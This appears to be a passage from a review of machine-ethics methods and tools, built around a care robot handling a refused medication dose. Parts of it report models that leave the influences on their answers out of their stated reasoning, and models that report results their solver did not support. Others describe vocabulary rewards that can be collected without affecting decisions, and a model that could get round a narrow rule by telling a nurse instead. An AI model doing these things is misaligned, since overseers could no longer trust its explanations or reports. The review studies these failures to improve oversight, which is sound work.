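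The claims about reasoning are weaker, because the models' choices depended on the problem. The models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and nearly always followed it in the doctor's dilemma. Only their style of justification stayed the same, so they don't fit Kasat and colleagues' argument that a system that gives the same output for different problems isn't reasoning about them.

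The evidence for decoupling has a similar weakness, because the breakdown by model treats breaking a rule as the principled choice, and abstract principles don't always favour breaking it. In the case of the refused dose, a model could appeal to the patient's dignity and accept the refusal, or to a universal duty to protect life and notify. A mismatch between stage and choice is therefore not necessarily incoherent. To find out whether a stated reason produced a decision, researchers have to change something that might have influenced the decision and see whether the decision changes.

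### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning text described the cue's influence. Three models trained to reason before answering described it much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o.

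Models that acknowledge hints more reliably can still fail to mention them most of the time. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in the same year, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they acknowledged hints at rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. They acknowledged a hint about the user's opinion in only 53.9% of cases.

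Many products show users only the final answer, which can omit information in the reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same questions and models as Young's study and covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases overall, and in 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledgement in Young's study. A hospital that relied on this model's explanations would therefore need to keep the reasoning text as well as the answer.

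Suppose the robot's instructions mention that the supervisor likes to know about every refusal. The model notifies her and explains that the missed dose was dangerous. Without the remark about the supervisor, it would have accepted the refusal. The danger may be real, so the explanation could be a sound justification, but it isn't faithful because it omits the remark that changed the decision. The hospital can detect this by running the same case with and without the remark. It could also vary the patient's age to check whether the robot reports elderly patients more readily.

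The published tests used factual questions with planted hints, so the rates may differ for ethical decisions. Such tests also detect only the influences that somebody thought to vary, and a model that mentions the supervisor's preference may still leave out another influence. The problem may not shrink as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

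### Training a model to reason from one theory

Developers could instead train a model to reason in a chosen way. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, reasoned through every dilemma under each theory, and the action it chose was treated as the correct answer for that theory. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas for which the answers differed between theories, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

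They used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

- The model received 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear.
- It received 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2.

The test questions did not mention any theory. An and Du scored how closely the model's choices matched each of the three theories, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not raise the virtue ethics score above its starting value of 0.586.

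These results show that training on about a hundred dilemmas can shift a model's choices on similar ones. The size of the shift is harder to judge because the scoring formula divides the match rates by a "temperature", which exaggerates the differences between them when it is small. With a temperature of 0.1, for example, match rates of 70%, 50% and 50% would become scores of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that the model followed utilitarianism 96.4% of the time. An and Du also reported the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the same 50 test dilemmas, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

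An and Du point out that the second reward, for using the right vocabulary, is too small for a wrong choice with that vocabulary to score higher than a correct choice without it (−1 + 2 is less than 3). But a correct choice always scores higher with the vocabulary than without it, whether or not those words had anything to do with the choice. If a hospital trained its robot this way, the word "autonomy" in an explanation would be poor evidence that autonomy had affected the robot's choice.

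### Ratings of moral advice

People rate moral advice from language models highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of OpenAI models, which The Decoder also describes in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, written by GPT-4o and by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but its ratings for nuance did not differ significantly from Appiah's.

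GPT-4o did well by the test Moor proposed, which judges a robot by how persuasive its justifications are. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote in their preprint that language models had "in some respects" reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such investigations with some skepticism.

Caution seems right, because the raters could only judge how the advice read. An earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's better ratings to its style and notes that the human texts came from undergraduates. Appiah is a much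 stronger comparison than an undergraduate, but style could have influenced the ratings of his advice too. Neither study followed anyone who took the advice or tested whether the stated reasons had produced it.

### Letting a rule engine decide

A hybrid design uses the language model for reading and writing but leaves the decision to explicit rules or cases. *DeonticBench* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a model translates text into a logical program and a separate solver runs it. For the care robot, the steps could be:

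1. The model extracts facts from the conversation and the patient's record, such as the name of the drug and the number of doses missed in a row.
2. A fixed table turns these facts into duty scores.
3. The two-clause principle or the precedents determine the action.
4. The model or a template phrases the explanation.

The model could also produce the duty scores itself, but it would then be making much of the moral judgement. Physicians often disagreed when they tagged recommendations with values, whereas two nurses can easily agree on how many doses a patient has missed.

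The first step is the weak point. Suppose the record says that one missed dose is harmless but two in a row are dangerous, and that the patient also missed last night's dose. Suppose, too, that the model overlooks last night's missed dose.

| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Doses missed in a row | 2 | 1 |
| Harm score for accepting | −1 | 0 |
| Notify minus accept | (+1, +1, −2) | (0, +1, −2) |
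| Precedent that binds | First (experts notified) | Second (experts accepted) |
| Two-clause principle | Notify | Accept |

Every step after the misreading is valid, but the robot accepts a dangerous refusal. It cites a precedent that matches its scores exactly and could print a flawless derivation. Its explanation is also faithful, since the false count did produce the decision. This is still better than a free-form answer, because a nurse who read "one missed dose" in the explanation could find the error immediately.

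### How often the translation fails

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on passages from real confidentiality agreements. Five models had to determine whether a passage implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither. In one condition, each model answered directly. In the others, it first translated the text into logical formulas, which either the model or a solver then judged.

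| Accuracy | Direct answer | Model judges formulas | Solver judges formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Giving the most common answer every time would have scored 48%. For four of the five models, the solver did worse than the model's direct answer, although it made no logical mistakes. It often answered "neither" because the formulas left out an assumption a reader would take for granted. Such a gap could be dangerous on the ward. If the model omitted the rule that two missed doses are harmful, a robot that accepts refusals by default would accept this one.

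The models also scored higher than the solver partly by not following their instructions. Wang and colleagues had told them to classify the formulas by running the solver, but all five sometimes skipped the formal reasoning and reported a classification that the solver did not support, which the researchers call "scope laundering". A hybrid robot should therefore take its decision directly from the rule engine, never from the model's report of that decision.

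### Checking what the model writes

A solver can detect some bad translations. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) uses a theorem prover to find syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model to look for claims that are too broad, such as "all animals are mammals". *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) presents a method that generates several translations and discards those that are contradictory or give no clear answer, but warns that the rest may still be wrong in meaning. A mistranslation such as "The patient has missed one dose" would pass all these checks because it is grammatical, consistent and plausible.

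In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit the model to a list of permitted facts. On the ward, it could record the number of missed doses as a fact, but not "notify" or "missing the dose is harmless", so only the rules could produce those conclusions. The model also reads the text twice. If the two readings disagree, or a check against the source fails, the system gives no answer.

On a set of contract questions, checking the source again removed a quarter of DeepSeek's wrong answers on which two readings had agreed, but the system also answered fewer questions. Most of the gain in accuracy on problems with several steps came from the solver, while the extra checks mainly helped the system determine when not to answer. This result is more favourable to solvers than what Wang and colleagues found, probably in part because filling in a short list of permitted facts is easier than freely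 translating legal prose. The care robot's task is closer to filling in a list.

How much a second reading helps depends on why the first one failed. Suppose each reading miscounts the missed doses 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong in 1% of cases. They disagree in 18%, and the robot then has to ask someone or check the record again. But if the note about last night's dose is in an unusual place, both readings may miss it for the same reason, so their agreement doesn't show that the count is right. Li and colleagues prove that extra votes cannot remove shared errors, and the model that checks the source can make the same errors.

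A model that refuses to answer some questions can miss ones it would have answered correctly. In a test on medical calculations, Li and colleagues had the same model answer the withheld questions without the checks. Accuracy over all questions rose by 13.9 percentage points for one model and 4.9 for another.

### Proving a verdict chosen in advance

Some hybrids use logic to test an explanation rather than to make the decision. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) used 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the verdict is that the carer ought to give it. The explanation is that the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision, so the reason against treatment no longer applies and the reason for it remains.

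A language model translates the premises, explanation and verdict into logic, and a theorem prover tries to derive the verdict. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic that has built-in rules for obligation and permission, reached a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). Such logics did better on the ethical arguments, while ordinary first-order logic did better on common-sense ones.

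Failed proofs are useful because they expose missing premises. In the fever case, the prover could not derive "you ought to treat" from "there is a reason to treat". The model then added the premise that you ought to treat when the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies. But this premise comes close to restating the verdict, and the proof doesn't show that it is true.

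Since the verdict is fixed from the start, a model could probably add premises that make either decision about the refused dose provable. To prove "notify", it could add that preventing harm comes first, and to prove "accept", it could add that the patient's wishes come first. Both sets of premises would pass the system's check for contradictions. A hospital could use this method to find the assumptions behind a policy and show them to the staff, but a successful proof is not a reason to trust the policy.

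### Who phrases the explanation

If the language model rewrites the derivation in friendlier words as the last step, it may drop the false count of missed doses or add a reason the derivation didn't use. That could reintroduce the problem the rule engine was meant to solve. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool that avoids this by generating its explanation trace from templates. The language model translates users' requests into formal statements, and the software rejects malformed ones and gives up after three failed attempts. The model can also discuss the result in prose, but the interface labels that prose as the model's. Template sentences are stiff, though a ward could show them beside the model's version so that staff can compare the two.

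A hybrid also loses some of the flexibility that made the language model attractive. The rule engine can use the patient's remark about the white tablet and the dizziness only if the list of permitted facts covers it. Otherwise the engine receives an ordinary refusal. Designers can add "possible side effect" to the list if they think of it, and a nurse can review the list beforehand, much as users of *Principles2Plan* review the rules that a model drafts. When a patient says something relevant that the list does not cover, the model could flag it, and the robot could ask her what she means before applying any rule.

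## Software for building, checking and testing ethical agents

A nurse can review a short list of permitted facts by reading it, but she can't tell by reading how 20 timed rules with exceptions will interact, or whether a program obeys them in every situation. Researchers have written software to check both, and to build the agent's decision procedure. Nearly all of it is research software, and some may be hard to obtain.

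### Programs for making the decision

HERA is a software library that tests actions against ethical principles such as double effect. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), the developer writes a causal model of the situation, then loads one of the library's built-in principles. HERA checks whether the principle's formulas are true in that model. The developer can also ask narrower questions, such as whether an action treats a particular person as a means or as an end.

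A person has to write the causal model beforehand, which is most of the work. Nallur points out that an agent that uses HERA cannot change its causal model when it gets new information. If a doctor stopped the patient's drug, HERA would still judge the patient's refusal by the old model until somebody replaced it.

The 2018 paper gives a project website for downloading HERA. A later version, Juno, can change the model's utilities when the context changes, which the smart home needed to do during the fire. Juno is part of MCAPL, a collection of software for programming and checking agents. Dennis objects to a published claim that nobody maintains MCAPL and says it has annual releases. One of them, *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), is free to download.

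GenEth, which learns a principle from an ethicist's verdicts on cases, is also free. Anderson and Anderson wrote it in Allegro Common Lisp, and the company that sells that language has an undated page offering GenEth only for Mac OS X. Apple stopped using that name years ago, so a team may have trouble running the program. The team would still have to write the code that scores a real refusal and applies the principle to the scores.

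### A language for written norms

The most active work concerns SLEEC rules, which have the form "when, then, unless". Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists to develop a formal language for these rules. The experts strongly preferred its wording to the "if, then, else" of ordinary programming, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

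A specification first defines events and measures. An event happens at one moment, such as a patient refusing a dose or the robot notifying the supervisor. A measure is a value the robot can look up when needed, such as whether missing this drug is dangerous. The rules then connect events and measures and can set deadlines.

Suppose the nurses on a ward write the first of these rules and a patients' group writes the second:

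- R1: when DoseRefused and missedDoseDangerous then NotifySupervisor within 10 minutes
- R2: when PrivacyRequested then not NotifySupervisor within 30 minutes

Each rule is reasonable, and neither mentions the event that triggers the other. SLEEC-TK, a publicly available toolkit, can check them for conflict in three steps:

1. It translates each rule into a process, which is a formal description of every sequence of events and clock ticks that the rule allows.
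2. It combines the two processes, so that only sequences allowed by both rules remain.
3. A program called FDR searches for a sequence after which nothing more can happen.

Here the search would find a case in which a patient asks for privacy and then immediately refuses a dangerous dose. After ten minutes, R1 stops the clock from advancing until the robot has notified the supervisor, but R2 forbids the notification for another 20 minutes. The clock can't advance and the robot can't act, which is called a deadlock. The toolkit also looks for cases in which the clock keeps running but the rules block every event forever. Two rules are free of conflict only if neither situation can occur.

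Whether the rules conflict depends on timing. If the patient refuses the dose 25 minutes after asking for privacy, the robot has until minute 35 to notify the supervisor, and the ban ends at minute 30. Someone checking the rules by hand with this example would conclude that they were compatible.

The software can't determine which rule should take priority. The staff could put safety above privacy by adding "unless missedDoseDangerous" to R2, or they could add an exception to R1 for patients who have asked for privacy. Either change removes the conflict.

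*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same conflict in rules for a wearable health monitor. One rule requires the monitor to notify a caregiver when the patient's risk is high. Another blocks the notification if the patient has asked for privacy and has not agreed to the notification. The paper's method generates SLEEC rules from a diagram of goals, each linked to a value such as autonomy, so people settling a conflict can see what each rule was meant to protect.

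### Faults that involve no contradiction

SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which is available on GitHub, translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks them together. Besides conflicts and redundant rules, it can find sets of rules that are insufficient or over-restrictive. A set is insufficient if the robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable, and over-restrictive if obeying the rules prevents something the robot needs to be able to do. Users have to specify what is undesirable and what is needed.

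*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an over-restrictive rule. A home robot must call emergency support when it finds a person on the floor, but if she does not assent, it must not call for several minutes. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would leave her without help. The repair limits the ban to people who are responsive. The robot then needs a way to check for a response, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answered.

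The same robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, which can conflict with the ban. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. That works if the robot calls as soon as it is allowed to. But if it waited 90 seconds after the alarm, and the person then fell and refused help, the ban would end 30 seconds after the deadline.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that users should resolve conflicts between rules before running the other checks, because those checks leave out any situation in which the rules contradict each other. If R1 and R2 still conflicted, a search for harmful gaps would skip the case of the patient who asks for privacy and then refuses a dangerous dose.

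### Trials with domain experts

Getir Yaman and colleagues had five experts, with backgrounds in law, ethics, psychology and engineering, write rules for a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. The researchers added some of their own, for a total of 38. The toolkit found 11 conflicting pairs and 28 redundant ones, and the experts agreed that all of them were real problems.

Some of these conflicts came from wording rather than moral disagreement. The dressing robot's three conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule but used different names for the robot's abilities. The experts also had to be more precise, since the language doesn't accept phrases such as "in a few minutes". A program needs that precision, but an expert may choose "10 minutes" only because the rule needs a number.

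Checking can be slow. The dressing robot's 21 rules took up to 38 minutes to check on a large server. When the researchers made every deadline four times as long, the checks took more than five hours, and with deadlines eight times as long, the check for redundancy didn't finish within its six-hour limit. The toolkit counts time in seconds, so the half-hour ban in R2 adds 1,800 ticks. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest using the largest unit that divides all the deadlines. For R1 and R2, that would be ten minutes, which would reduce the ban to three ticks. They had not yet built this into the toolkit.

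Kolyakov and colleagues worked with eight people, including a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, who wrote 233 rules. LEGOS-SLEEC found 40 problems in them. The participants complained that its reports contained too much irrelevant information, so the researchers removed most of it. All four people who then tried both versions understood and fixed problems faster with the new one. However, each person used the two versions on different rules, and the new version also autocompleted words.

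SLEEC-TK's reports are hard for a lawyer or a nurse to read because they consist of event names followed by a long row of clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain each conflict in plain English and suggest two ways to resolve it. Two small groups of experts had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with four faults. Both groups fixed all four with the language model and two without it. Both used the model first, so they may have been more tired when they worked without it, but they had also had more practice.

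The trial counted a fault as fixed when the toolkit no longer reported it. By that standard, deleting R2 would count as a success, even though the patients would lose their privacy. A language model that suggests repairs can therefore influence the ward's policy, even if its only task was to explain a contradiction. The patients' group would need to see every change to its rule.

### Proving how an agent will decide

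Consistent rules only help if the robot follows them. Model checking tests whether it does by examining every state that a model of the system can reach. An ordinary test covers only some refusals, while a model checker covers every combination of inputs and order of events in the model.

AJPF, the model checker in MCAPL, works on BDI agents, which store their beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. The developer writes the agent in one of MCAPL's programming languages and states a property that should always hold. For the care robot, one such property is:

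□((B refused ∧ B dangerous) → ◇ I notify)

B stands for "the robot believes", I for "the robot intends to", □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". In words, whenever the robot believes that the patient has refused a dose and that missing it is dangerous, it will eventually intend to notify the supervisor.

AJPF runs the agent in a modified version of Java's virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes how the machine marks each point at which the run could continue in more than one way, then returns to these points until it has explored all the alternatives. If the property fails in any run, AJPF can give the developer that run as a counterexample. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), this approach has the advantage of checking the actual program, so nobody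 has to build a separate model that might differ from it.

The number of possibilities grows quickly. Two beliefs that can each be true or false have four combinations, while 20 have more than a million, and beliefs can change during a run. Dennis and colleagues therefore divided the checks on their unmanned aircraft into three parts, which Dennis's slides describe:

- They gave the agent unnamed plans with every possible combination of violations, and checked that it always chose the least unethical one.
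- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.
- They varied whether the plans succeeded, and checked again that the agent always made the least unethical choice.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports as its main result that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available plans were worse. The property about roads is narrower because it depends on the consequences the researchers assigned. The same kind of agent preferred a road when the only field had power lines across it.

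The property for the care robot has a practical weakness, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A robot that planned to notify the supervisor next week would satisfy it. SLEEC-TK can check deadlines, but only in a design drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and not in the finished program. Other tools can translate a checked design into code. Calinescu and colleagues describe a kitchen robot designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. In the counterexample, the robot fetched ingredients while somebody lay on the floor, and it called for help after five minutes instead of the permitted four.

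### Wrong beliefs and wrong rules

Dennis and Fisher define verification as establishing that a system meets its specified requirements. A proof therefore doesn't show that the robot's information is accurate or that the requirements are good.

The property for the refused dose applies only when the robot believes that the patient has refused. If its speech recognition mistakes "not now" for "yes", the robot doesn't notify anyone, and the property still holds. SLEEC rules have a similar limitation because the language assumes that the robot can look up every measure immediately. This is realistic for room temperature, but a nurse may need ten minutes of conversation to find out whether a patient is confused.

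A proof also can't correct a bad specification. The ranks in the aircraft's printed code are reversed, so an agent running that code could be proven to always follow its ranking and would still fly into the manned aircraft.

Dennis recommends two further checks that could catch such mistakes. One tests the agent against overriding safety concerns and legal requirements, which the designers state separately from its ethical rules. The other tests what the agent does in particular scenarios. A requirement that the aircraft never hit a manned aircraft when it could turn away would have exposed the reversed ranks. These checks depend on a good list of requirements, but stating that people must leave a burning house is easier than foreseeing how several utilities will combine.

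### Enforcing rules while the agent runs

A team can add software that intervenes when a robot is about to break a rule, instead of proving beforehand that the robot will follow its rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, SLEEC@run.time, built for a robot that helps people with diabetes through their exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The program monitors the robot, compares the situation with nine SLEEC rules and changes the robot's behaviour where necessary. Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest of the software. In simulation and on a real robot, the program kept the robot within the rules and hardly slowed it down.

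One of the nine rules shows how much depends on the exact meaning of "unless". When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

1. If she has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she is.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

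De Sanctis and colleagues say that the last exception whose condition is true takes priority, which would mean that the robot alerts the nurse as soon as it knows the patient is in pain. But they also say that the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, which would mean that it might first urge a patient in pain to continue. They add that the robot's ordinary program, not this rule, should handle severe problems.

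Researchers also disagree about how to translate "unless" into logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises two earlier translations that treat it as "or". When a rule has several exceptions, "*p* or *q* or *r*" is not equivalent to "*p* or *q*, and *p* or *r*", so the result depends on how the programmer groups the exceptions. A ward should therefore test its rules on cases where two exceptions apply to the same patient.

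The same approach is possible for agents that use machine learning or language models. Calinescu and colleagues propose including examples of compliance and violation in the agent's training data, and running the rules as separate guardrails that can block its actions. With the guardrails, the hospital could change a rule without retraining the agent. In general, a rule language for such an agent has to specify what triggers a rule, under what conditions it applies, and what happens to the agent's proposed action.

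Guardrails of this kind restrict only the actions named in the rules. R2 forbids the robot to notify the supervisor, but a language model could obey this rule and still tell a nurse, who then tells the supervisor. To prevent this, designers would have to describe the forbidden result more broadly, for example as disclosing the refusal to any member of staff. The software would also have to recognise a disclosure in ordinary conversation.

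*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that standard logic solvers, which are readily available for robots, can apply SLEEC rules directly, but warns that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

### Testing the agent and recording what it did

Testing can find faults that a proof does not cover, because a test can include the microphone, the drug database and the ways real patients say no. In 2018, Bjørgen and colleagues published a collection of dilemmas as benchmarks for testing ethical decision-making itself. Ethical Smart Grid, a simulator for learning agents that share electricity, tests how agents behave over many steps. Neither is about nursing, so a ward would need its own cases. De Sanctis and colleagues have published their rehabilitation scenario and its rules as a benchmark for other researchers, and the scenario is much closer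 to the care robot's work.

A useful test set would vary both the duty scores and how the patient refuses. She might shake her head, say "later", or pretend to swallow the tablet. The testers should also include R1 and R2 with different intervals between the request for privacy and the refusal, since only some intervals produce a conflict.

Some mistakes will still happen after the robot enters service, and the staff then need a record of what it perceived and why it acted. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Dennis's slides describe a robot by Bremner and colleagues that has one. Its planner suggests actions, a simulation predicts their results, a decision module chooses the most ethical alternative, and the black box records the process. The IEEE 7001 standard covers the transparency of autonomous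 systems more generally and defines testable levels for different groups, such as users and accident investigators.

For each refusal, the care robot's recorder would need to store at least what the robot heard, which version of the drug record it used, the values of the measures, the rule that applied and the time. If the robot had counted one missed dose instead of two, an investigator could find the error by comparing the recorded values with the patient's chart. Without the measures, she would know only that the robot had accepted the refusal.

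Recording also creates a privacy problem. A robot that obeys R2 keeps the patient's refusal from the supervisor for half an hour, but the recorder has already stored it. The ward therefore needs a rule about who may read the record and when.

### What a team would still have to build

The tools differ in who has supplied their moral content so far, and in how much they leave to the team.

| Tool | Availability | Who has supplied the content | What the team has to add |
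|---|---|---|---|
| HERA | Project website as of 2018; Juno version in MCAPL | Researchers, for published dilemmas | A causal model of each situation |
| GenEth | Free download for Mac OS X, undated | Mainly the project's own ethicist | Duty scores and a program that applies the principle |
| SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC | Both public | Lawyers, ethicists, doctors and others, in small trials | Measures, and a design to check |
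| AJPF | In MCAPL, with a release in 2024 | Researchers, who wrote the aircraft's plans by hand | The agent program and its properties |
| SLEEC@run.time | Scenario and rules published | Researchers, with comments from outside experts | Connections to the robot's sensors and actions |

The SLEEC tools have the best evidence of use by domain experts, and people are still developing them. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial covering the whole process, from collecting the rules to checking a design, again with the dressing robot as the example. But the trials measured how well experts could write and repair rules, not whether patients were better off with a robot that followed them.

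A team could combine several of these tools. GenEth's search could produce the clause that prefers an action whose harm-prevention difference is at least 1. SLEEC measures can be numbers, so the team could write the clause as "when DoseRefused and harmDifference >= 1 then NotifySupervisor within 10 minutes", check it against R2, and have SLEEC@run.time enforce it. None of the tools in the table calculates the harm difference from the patient's chart and what she said, so someone would still have to write that program.

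If the team can't build a reliable version of that program, or can't repair a failure at any other stage, Calinescu and colleagues would have the team cancel the robot. They count this as a good result because it keeps a robot that might violate people's norms off the ward.
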